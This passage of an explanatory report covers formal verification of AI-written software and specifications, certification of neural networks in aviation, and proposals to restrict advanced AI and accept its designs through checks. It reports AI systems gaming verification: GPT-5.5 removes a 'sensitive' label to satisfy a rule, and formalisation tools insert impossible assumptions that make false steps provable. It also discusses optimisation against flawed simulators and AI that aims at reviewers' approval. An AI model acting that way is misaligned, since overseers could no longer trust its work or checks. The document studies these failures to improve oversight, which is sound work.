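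Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved more ambitious properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One is *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read older messages. Another is *post-compromise security*, which means a conversation can become secret again after an attacker steals its keys. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents searched for proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

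The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions. Reading those 26,000 lines at 200 an hour would take 130 hours, and an expert would probably need longer to think about them, but a small team can do this.

Signal's users also have needs that these properties don't cover. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed an attack on Yemen in a Signal group after one of them had mistakenly added a journalist to it. The encryption worked as intended. Preventing such mistakes might require a different way of showing who is in a group, and designers would have to test it with people.

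### A bug in a program that Lean had proved correct

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved it correct without human help. The main theorem states that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. The theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. Other evidence rules this out, since the agents also proved properties of the compression method and, according to Lean's slides, the program passed zlib's test suite.

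*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation because a Claude agent might give up early if it knew the code had proofs. The agent spent a night and most of a day testing the program with 16 fuzzers in parallel. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, and called it one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

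It did find two faults outside the proofs. Each entry in a ZIP file begins with information such as the size of the compressed data. The part of lean-zip that reads this information had no theorems about it, and it tried to allocate as much memory as the stated size required. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash the program. Ordinary unzip software first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file.

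The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum is too large and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and tries to put far more data there, so it overwrites other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

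The faults were in the same kinds of places as most of those Fonseca and colleagues had found nine years earlier. In a 2011 study of C compilers, also cited in the blog, extensive random testing found bugs in CompCert's unproved front end but none in its proved optimisations. AI will probably reproduce this pattern for a while, since agents tend to prove the parts that are easiest to describe mathematically. Reading a badly formed file is hard to describe that way because somebody has to decide what the program should do with it.

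Proof assistant kernels played no part in either fault. The proofs were valid, and a second kernel would have accepted them too.

### When AI writes the specification

An AI model can also write the specification and the description of the program. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, consider this the main danger, because nobody may check whether either is right. They still think such work is very good for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a model formalise some of the company's software and received 16 sets of fixes after a few short prompts. But even if a model's description of a program has no more bugs, the program itself may still have some.

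One of their examples concerns Etcd, a database whose servers use a method called Raft to agree on the same data. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd's version of Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed all the checks but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

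An easy way to find such errors is to run the description and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. For stronger evidence, engineers can replace the language model with a translator that follows fixed rules. If they find a mistake in one of the rules, fixing that rule corrects the mistake for every program.

Models also change the statements they are supposed to formalise. In work by Cornish and colleagues that Tolmach and Klaus describe, a tool received the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The tool translated the step into Lean but added the assumption that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. An impossible assumption implies every statement, so the false step became provable. The tools that were best at formalising true statements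 made such silent changes most often.

The gap can be large. Lean accepted 89.5% of one agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5% of them were faithful to the originals. In another study, specifications written by language models sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and models judging these specifications missed a quarter of the failures. Having a second model check the specification therefore helps, but leaves many mistakes undetected.

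An incomplete specification can cause trouble even if every line of it is right. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) describes an application that puts messages it can't process into a "dead-letter queue" so that engineers can examine them later. People often copy this queue to less protected storage, so the specification required that it never contain a message labelled "sensitive". GPT-5.5 quickly produced a design that passed verification by removing the label from any sensitive message that couldn't be processed.

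The design satisfied the stated rule, just as the empty list satisfies the bad specification for sorting. Anyone who knew why the rule existed would reject the design at once, but the checker tested only whether the design met the rule.

AI models don't always exploit mistakes in the definitions a proof relies on. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics in the company's paper on a system called VEIL. A mistake in the trusted definitions had made one theorem weaker than the VEIL paper claimed. Claude proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the formal statements easier for its staff to review.

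### Can people judge a specification?

Reviewers would be a good safeguard if they could see what a formal specification permits. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which also helped develop ACAS X. They first looked for existing evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented formal specifications as understandable to people. None included a test of that claim on anyone but its own authors.

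Their experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants saw a starting position and a specification of how the blue robots would move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds times to ordinary logical statements. An invented example shows why the task is difficult: "At some time in the next 20 steps, the robot is at the flag. At some time in the next 20 steps, the robot is at home." A robot that fetches the flag and returns home meets both conditions and wins. But a robot that starts at home and walks to the flag also meets both, even if it never returns and so loses. To notice this, a participant who has found a winning plan has to keep looking for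 a losing one that also meets the specification.

The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from formal methods research groups. All received instructions and practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 of 60 cases, and the researchers paid extra for correct answers. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given about 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have given about 50%.

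Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were usually wrong when a specification permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. If the same happens in real reviews, people will approve most of the specifications they ought to reject.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with score was 0.28). But the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Participants preferred the English text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so the difficulty can't have come only from unfamiliar symbols.

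The experiment is limited because it included few experts and all participants were new to the task. Professional engineers might do better after months with one system. Participants also had no software to help them, although a computer could have searched for a losing plan in each case. Such a search requires a formal definition of winning. That definition is easy to write for a game, but in a hospital or a cockpit people may disagree about what counts as success or fail to think of everything that matters.

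A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), tested whether better teaching would help. Isabelle Hurley, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had some participants learn actively by working through problems, in some cases with feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between these participants and those who had neither active learning nor feedback.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked students and researchers familiar with a similar logic whether a single sequence of events satisfied a specification. These participants did considerably better. They had more training and only two answers to choose from, which explains some of the difference. Judging one sequence is also simpler than imagining all the sequences a specification allows.

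### Judging examples instead

This suggests asking people about examples. Few users can find the flaw in the first sorting specification by reading the formula, but almost anyone who saw the list 3, 1, 3 turned into an empty list would know something had gone wrong.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Sarah Fakhoury, Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues describe a tool they built on this idea. A user describes a program in ordinary language, and a language model generates several candidates and some tests. The tool shows the user a test, such as an input with the output that one candidate would give, and asks whether this is the intended behaviour. It discards candidates that are inconsistent with the user's answer.

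Suppose a user asks for a program that "removes duplicates" from a list. For the input 1, 2, 2, 3, one candidate returns 1, 2, 3, and another, which removes every number that occurs more than once, returns 1, 3. Both readings are reasonable, and asking the user one question is enough to settle which they meant.

In a study with 15 programmers, those who used the tool were significantly more likely to judge correctly whether AI-generated code was right, and reported less mental effort. The researchers also tested the method with four language models on two standard sets of Python problems. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the model's first choice of program was correct rose by an average of 46 percentage points.

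The second result is an upper estimate of what real users would achieve, because it came from a simulated user who always answered correctly. The human study was small, and its problems were short functions whose correct output a programmer can work out in a minute. Nobody could approve an example that quickly if it involved an aircraft's flight path or the dose a medical pump delivers over several hours.

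The results from Fakhoury and colleagues are also not directly comparable with the 45% from the capture-the-flag experiment. Fakhoury and colleagues studied programmers who knew what they wanted a function to do, while Siu and colleagues asked a mixed group about every plan that a rule allowed. Together, the experiments suggest that people are better at recognising a wrong result than at deducing that a specification permits one.

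Cunha applied the same idea to whole designs. For the message application, the user adds two *scenarios*, which are short sequences of events. The design must forbid the sequence in which a message arrives, someone labels it sensitive, and it then fails. It must allow the sequence in which a message arrives and fails, someone then labels it sensitive, and the application sends it back for another attempt. With these scenarios, GPT-5.5 produced the intended design on its first attempt. The verifier can check every new design against the scenarios, but it can't check a design against a general instruction in English.

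In tests on twelve variants of three applications, scenarios led to the intended design more consistently than English instructions did. With very few scenarios, though, the model sometimes produced a design that fitted those cases too narrowly. Cunha also had the model propose scenarios for the user to accept or reject. This recovered the intended design in most variants if the model proposed enough scenarios, but it sometimes missed a kind of behaviour altogether. The tests used only one AI model, and they measured the resulting designs, not how reliably people classify scenarios.

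A more cautious system leaves people in charge of the written criteria. In *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026) present a prototype in which up to four language models each propose conditions a product should meet. The user compares and edits the proposals and must approve a final version, and the system records every change. They don't claim that this makes the criteria more accurate, but the records could help test whether it does, for example by showing whether users correct mistakes or simply accept whatever reads well.

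Approved examples and proofs can complement each other. A proof covers every input but may concern the wrong property. An example tests that property against what the user wants, though only for one input. Before attempting a proof, engineers can use examples to test the specification by checking that it accepts outputs the user has approved and rejects those the user has not.

The choice of examples then matters a great deal. Approving 1, 2, 3 as the result of sorting 3, 1, 2 rules out the program that returns an empty list, but not the two that mishandle repeated numbers. A tool can look for inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs and show those to the user. If all the candidates drop repeated numbers, comparing them won't reveal the error, and somebody has to think of trying 3, 1, 3.

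## Neural networks in aircraft certification

Developers of conventional aircraft software have to show the approving authority that the program works and why each part of the code is there. They can't justify the parts of a trained neural network in the usual way, so regulators and standards bodies in the US and Europe are writing new rules for machine learning. The main rules were still drafts in late 2026.

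### What DO-178C asks for

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. The amount of work it requires depends on the software's *design assurance level*. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where a failure would not affect safety.

Engineers write requirements for the software and break them down into *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can find the lines that implement any requirement and the requirement behind any line.

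Testers base their tests on the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. The purpose of this *structural coverage analysis*, according to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), is to show that the tests are adequate or to provide data for improving them. Suppose that a program should sound a warning when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and its landing gear is up:

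| Level | What the tests have to achieve | Smallest set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| C | Run every statement | Low with gear up |
| B | Also make every decision come out both ways | Low with gear up, high with gear up |
| A | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | Low with gear up, high with gear up, low with gear down |

The analysis also exposes functions that nobody asked for. If a programmer left in a line that silences the warning whenever a maintenance switch is on, no requirement would mention the switch and no test would turn it on. The analysis would show that the line never ran, and the engineers would have to justify it or remove it. *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*, by LDRA, which sells tools for this work, lists dead code and unintended functionality among the possible findings. But the analysis can't find a harmful function that somebody asked for,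 such as MCAS on the 737 MAX.

### Why a trained network does not fit

A typical network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive, or otherwise passes on zero. Programmers write a short piece of code for this arithmetic, and training sets the weights.

Engineers can check that a neural network's code multiplies and adds correctly. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats the trained network as replacing the low-level requirements, so engineers can also trace the code to the network. The difficulty is that they can't trace the network's thousands of weights to the aircraft's requirements.

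Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, add that people usually can't write low-level requirements for the tasks that need a network. Nobody can list the combinations of pixels that make up a runway, which is why developers train a network to recognise one. The paper proposes other traces, based on possible equivalents of code and low-level requirements in a network.

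Structural coverage of a neural network is easy to achieve and means very little, because a single input runs every line of the code that does the arithmetic. Testers could also require every unit to be both on and off at some point, but a few inputs might achieve that too. The network's behaviour depends on the pattern of units that are on and off, and a network with 300 units has 2^300 conceivable patterns, or about 10^90.

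The search for unintended functions fails for the same reason. In a network, a function like the forgotten maintenance switch would be spread over weights that also serve intended functions, so it would not show up in testing as a line of code that never runs. Every test would use those weights. The FAA sees a similar problem with the standard analysis of failure modes, because engineers may be unable to identify the network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

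### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, can tell an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. An early table of turn advisories, computed by the same kind of optimization as the airliner version, took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical certified aircraft computers. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues showed that a neural network could reproduce the table's scores in about a thousandth of the space.

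The resulting prototype had 45 networks, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. The aircraft selects one based on its previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft reach similar altitudes (nine values). The chosen network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,300 adjustable numbers.

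This case is unusually favourable for certification because the table is a precise reference, and engineers can compare a network with it at every point that has an entry. But real aircraft are usually between those points. There, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring entries, as Cleaveland and colleagues explain, while a network calculates an answer directly. Nothing guarantees that this answer is sensible, and where two advisories have nearly equal scores, a small error can change the direction of the turn.

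Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of inputs. In a toy example, the network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 5, and two units, *a* = max(0, *x* − 2) and *b* = max(0, 3 − *x*). Its output is *a* + *b*, and we want to prove that the output is always at least 1.

| Units that are on | Values of *x* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Only *b* | 0 to 2 | 3 − *x*, so at least 1 |
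| Both | Between 2 and 3 | (*x* − 2) + (3 − *x*) = 1 |
| Only *a* | 3 to 5 | *x* − 2, so at least 1 |
| Neither | None, since *x* would have to be at most 2 and at least 3 | – |

Within each row the network is an ordinary linear formula, so four cases cover infinitely many inputs. With 300 units, there are far too many cases to check one by one. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that put off deciding whether each unit was on or off as long as possible and ruled out many combinations at once. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

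Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It also found that the network could give the wrong advice when the aircraft were far apart in altitude and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network was supposed to continue that turn or report that the conflict was over, but for at least one input it did neither. Neither result required anyone to explain what any unit did.

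Faster tools soon followed, including one that Shiqi Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 to be on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex. Most of this work concerned single decisions, but a collision results from a series of them. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision.

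The networks had passed many proofs without being safe, because the properties chosen for proof did not together guarantee that aircraft would avoid collisions. The fault could have come from the early table or from compressing it into networks. The networks were also a research prototype, and the standard RTCA published for ACAS Xu in 2020 uses tables.

### The new rules and their status

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaces the broken traceability links with what it calls *learning assurance*. Since engineers can't justify each weight, they have to justify the process that produced the weights. They define the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which the network has to work, and show that the data represent those conditions. They then train the network and test it on separate data.

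EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* shows this process as a W-shaped diagram that overlaps the usual V for the rest of the system. The W has extra strokes partly because engineers verify the network twice, once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The conversion may round the weights, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the installed one.

Researchers at DLR, the German aerospace centre, tried the approach on collision avoidance in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They started with a description of how people would use the system and derived the network's design domain from it. This order matters because a data set can perfectly represent a domain that is too narrow. A domain for landing software that left out tailwinds on wet runways would recreate the gap that contributed to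 the Warsaw accident.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends them to become a common framework for different areas of aviation. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. A second proposal is meant to connect the framework to the existing rules for each area. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that this proposal would come in 2026, but EASA did not include it in a list of its recent work that September.

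The FAA also distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing and which the FAA treats as a research topic. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require only that a system perform its intended function and that its failures be acceptably rare or mild. The detailed guidance on how to show this is inadequate, so the FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first and agree on the evidence project by project.

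The most detailed replacement is a standard called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, which SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the two organizations, contrasts conventional design, done "by humans for humans", with learned models that people can't directly understand. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, up to level C. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments.

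| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026, comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, not yet binding |
| FAA roadmap | Version I, July 2024, with no apparent successor |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft |

The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present. The joint committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for ED-324. The earlier target was June.

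The cap at level C is sensible while engineers have so little experience, but it depends on someone assigning the levels correctly. Boeing rated MCAS "major", which corresponds to level C.

### Who has to understand what

According to the FAA, conventional methods assume that "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". The new proposals drop that assumption for the inside of the network but still hold the designer responsible for what the network does. EASA lists limits to human comprehension among the problems its guidance must address. It distinguishes explainability for people who develop a system, approve it or investigate it after an accident from explainability for pilots and controllers using it.

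In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of detail should suit the situation. Together with the FAA's roadmap, this gives a fairly clear division:

| Person | What they have to understand |
|---|---|
| Engineer | The intended function, the design domain, the data, the training process, and how well the network performs and where it stops working |
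| Certifying authority | Enough about the same evidence to judge it, with independent assessment of what its own staff can't review |
| Pilot | The system's modes, normal operation, malfunctions and limits, well enough to intervene |

Everyone must have some understanding of the need and the behaviour. Neither authority expects anyone to explain the individual weights, so it is enough to understand the mechanism at the level of the data and the training process.

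The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, this would exclude most neural networks. Pilots already rely on software they cannot explain, but they can assume that an engineer knows what each part is for. The objection is strongest after an accident, when investigators have to find out what went wrong and whether a repair will prevent it from happening again.

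For AI used as an engineering tool, EASA may not require engineers to qualify the tool if they fully and independently verify everything it produces. Otherwise, they have to qualify it to a standard that matches the risk. EASA would therefore accept that engineers do not understand how the tool works if their checks are complete, but complete checks are very demanding for most products.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

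The *Overarching Properties* are an attempt to state what any approval has to establish, whatever the technology. They grew out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA report that is not official guidance, defines three:

- **Intent**: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need.
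- **Correctness**: the product does what the record describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

Intent is close to requirements validation, and correctness is close to verification. The working group avoided the words "validation" and "verification" because people tend to ignore a new definition of a term they think they know.

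Innocuity allows for extra parts, provided they are harmless. An engineer may reuse a component when the aircraft needs only half of it, or make a design decision that adds a function no stakeholder asked for. In conventional software, traces and coverage analysis help find these extras so that someone can judge whether they are harmless.

Holloway explains the idea with an imaginary oracle called Quinn, who always tells the truth. If Quinn confirms that a product has all three properties, an official can approve it without knowing anything about how it works or who built it. On this view, understanding the design matters only as a way of finding out whether the properties hold. But Holloway adds that no such oracle exists, and that officials will still need insight into how developers work, at least until there are substantial breakthroughs.

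Innocuity is hard to apply to a network because nobody can say which part of it the record does not require. If engineers counted every weight as required, innocuity would be trivially true and any hidden behaviour would become a question of correctness. It seems more useful to ask whether the network can behave in harmful ways that nobody asked for.

Engineers can sometimes limit the risk from a neural network without understanding its mechanism. One way is to prove a limit on the outputs for every possible input, as Katz and colleagues did for some properties. This works when the input is five numbers with clear physical meanings. It is much harder for a camera image, because someone would have to define mathematically which possible images show a runway. Another way is to restrict what the rest of the aircraft does with the output. If a network can only display a maintenance message, even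 a very strange output can do little damage.

Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes a neural network that estimated the health of a battery in the backup power supply for an aircraft's flight recorder. Its assessors established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative enough. The application was only level D, so this case is weak evidence about networks that steer an aircraft.

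Paul, Prince and colleagues address a much harder example in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA report from GE. They use the properties to build a safety argument for a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway at level A, two levels above the limit in the draft standard. Officials can use such an argument to see which claims need evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence easier to obtain.

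### Run-time assurance

If engineers can't rule out harmful behaviour in advance, they can try to stop it during flight. In *run-time assurance*, a simple monitor checks a complex component's behaviour and switches control to a simple backup before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. Engineers certify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them in the conventional way, so the complex component can be a neural network that nobody understands.

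Monitoring is well suited to keeping a drone inside a permitted area. Suppose a drone flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take up to a second to respond, the drone covers another 20 metres, so the monitor has to step in at least 70 metres from the boundary. The monitor needs data on the drone's position, speed and braking ability, but no information about why the network produced that course.

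Like the lift controller, the calculation relies on assumptions about the environment. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 100 metres to stop and overshoots the boundary by 30 metres. A false position reading could also cause errors in both the network and the monitor, so the monitor should have its own sensor.

Run-time assurance helps much less when recognising danger is as hard as the original task. A monitor for a runway alignment system can reject a sudden, violent turn, but rejecting a gentle turn towards a parallel taxiway requires locating the runway. If a simple program could do that reliably, the aircraft might not need the network. Engineers can add a detector for images unlike the training data, as in one of the cases Daw and Holloway describe. But such detectors are usually statistical and can also miss things, so they don't provide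 the simple, fully understood monitor on which the argument for run-time assurance depends.

The method also needs a safe alternative. A drone can often stop or land, but an aircraft seconds from a collision has no such option, because giving no instruction may be as deadly as giving the wrong one. Handing control to a pilot is safe only if the pilot can understand what is happening in time, which the MAX crews could not do.

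For ACAS Xu, the original table can serve as the backup, as in a hybrid that Mathieu Damour, Claire Pagetti and colleagues proposed in 2021. Engineers divide the possible encounters into small regions and try to prove that, within each region, the network gives only advice that the table would allow. The aircraft uses the network where the proof succeeds and stored pieces of the table where it fails. This saves most of the memory as long as the proof succeeds almost everywhere. The hybrid also carries over any mistakes in the table, and it is possible only because a validated table already existed to compare the network with.

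## Proposals to use restricted AI for designs accepted on checks

Aviation regulators limit what a neural network may control. Some AI safety researchers have proposed other limits for very capable AI, such as restricting what it knows, which tasks it gets or what code computers will run. People could then use its designs largely because the designs had passed checks, without trusting the AI.

### Limits on what the AI knows

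Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine using a highly capable AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. In trials on invented cities, it produces sensible plans supported by arguments and figures. Officials must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build the result.

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the plan more if the AI had no *human model*, meaning it had not learned what people want, believe or approve of. An AI that can predict what officials will approve may produce a plan that suits the officials better than the passengers. Without a human model, the AI can't aim at approval, so the officials' judgement is a more independent audit. A faulty AI without a human model would also find it harder to manipulate people. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive, but they want more practical research on AI without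 human models.

STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. People would use transparency tools to inspect the model's internal workings and make sure it considered nothing outside those fields. Such a model might make valuable progress on protein folding or nanotechnology. It would be much less useful for making later AI systems safe, since that work requires knowledge of people.

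Either idea would be a large change from current practice, because the leading models learn from very large amounts of human writing. Claude, which wrote the proofs for 123 open-source libraries, is not a restricted AI in this sense.

### Limits on tasks and on code

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals, and proposes a collection of services instead, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service does a limited job with fixed limits on its time and resources. "Design this bracket by Friday" could be a service, but "keep the city's bridges safe" could not. These limits apply to the task rather than to what the AI knows, since a translation service would still need detailed knowledge of the world.

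*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model for each task. Drexler later restated the idea with language models in mind in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. The change matters for auditing because a general language model given a narrow task still contains a lot of information about what reviewers like.

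Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would allow the AI to know anything but restrict what computers run. Their plan has four steps:

1. AI discovers the knowledge and algorithms that a program needs.
2. People write a formal specification, with help from AI.
3. AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A simple checker, which the AI did not write, confirms the proof. Secure hardware refuses to run any program without one.

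The checker can be very small; one that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has 300 lines of Python. They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks seem too messy to prove things about. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method studied a neural network that had learned to add and wrote Python code that did the same. The researchers then proved that the code worked for all numbers, including those outside the training data.

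Step 3 looks much more realistic than it did in 2023, now that AI has proved properties of real software on a large scale. But step 2 still depends on people knowing what to ask for.

### A deck panel for a footbridge

Suppose a restricted AI designs a metal deck panel for a footbridge. The engineers give it the relevant physics, the properties of several alloys and the limits below, which are invented for this example. They ask for the lightest panel that meets those limits.

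| Written requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Carries 5 kilonewtons per square metre | Simulation, then a load test |
| Sags by less than 10 millimetres under that load | Simulation, then a load test |
| Survives 10 million load cycles | Fatigue test |
| Holds no standing water | Spray test |
| Fits the existing bolts | Measurement |

The AI produces an open lattice with holes 40 millimetres wide that passes every check. On the bridge, the tip of a walking stick goes through a hole. Guide dogs refuse to cross, the thin bars are slippery in frost, and dropped keys fall into the river. Maintenance workers can't reach the bolts with gloves on. The engineers wanted to avoid all these problems, but nobody had written them down.

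A second panel, with 8-millimetre holes, would also have passed, but it weighs 4 kilograms more. The AI has no information that favours the second panel. The engineers could add a maximum hole size, but then a person would have supplied the missing need. The developers could instead train the AI on data about pedestrians, but then it would have a human model. Making the restricted AI more intelligent would give the engineers better lattices, but it wouldn't give the AI information about walking sticks.

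The restriction can't be perfect because, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. The load limit in the example describes a dense crowd. A clever AI might infer from it that many small moving objects cross the bridge, but it would need much more information to learn about guide dogs.

People, or another AI that knows about people, must therefore validate the design. People could do this by running a trial with pedestrians on a few sample panels. A separate AI reviewer could preserve much of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because the designing AI would have no model of the reviewer's preferences, but someone would still have to validate the reviewing AI.

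### Selection against an imperfect check

Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem of audits to teaching to the test. A high exam mark is good evidence of knowledge if the student studied the subject, but weaker evidence if the student studied only past exams. Similarly, passing a check is weaker evidence of a design's quality if an AI optimized the design to pass that check.

A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an AI generates panels and a simulator scores them, with a pass mark of 85. Of these panels, 20% are sound and score 90, 79.2% are weak and score 50, and 0.8% are weak but score 100 because they exploit an error in the simulator.

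If an engineer picks one panel at random and it passes, the chance that it is sound is 20 ÷ 20.8, or 96%. But if the AI generates a batch and submits only the highest-scoring panel, a single panel that exploits the error will score higher than every sound one.

| Panels in the batch | Chance that at least one exploits the error | Chance that the winner is sound, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 96% |
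| 10 | 7.7% | 91% |
| 100 | 55% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The simulator and the mix of panels are the same in every row. If the AI submitted a random passing panel instead of the highest-scoring one, the chance would stay at 96% for any batch size. The damage therefore comes from selecting the highest score, not from generating many candidates. Training an AI on the simulator's scores could be worse still, because it would make panels that score well because of the error more common.

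Engineers can protect themselves by holding back a check that the AI never optimizes against. A load test on a real panel would expose an error in the simulator, just as a chamber test could have exposed one in the evolved antenna. However, this protection weakens if the engineers keep sending failed designs back to the AI. If the load test misses 2% of weak panels and the AI submits a new weak panel each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes within 50 rounds. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise this problem but consider it less serious than optimization inside the AI, which applies selection pressure far more often.

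Removing the AI's model of humans therefore protects only some of the checks. The AI can't tailor a panel to the reviewers' tastes, but it can exploit the simulator just as well as any other AI.

### Whether checking is easier than making

The proposals are attractive partly because checking a design seems to take less effort and skill than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Another example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. However, trying out a website won't reveal whether it leaks passwords.

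In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. Wentworth thinks people get the opposite impression from a class of mathematical problems defined as those with easily checked solutions.

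Paul Christiano, who has proposed having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, replied that the relevant evidence comes from ordinary work, where reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. A customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can reject it and ask for one where the answer is obvious.

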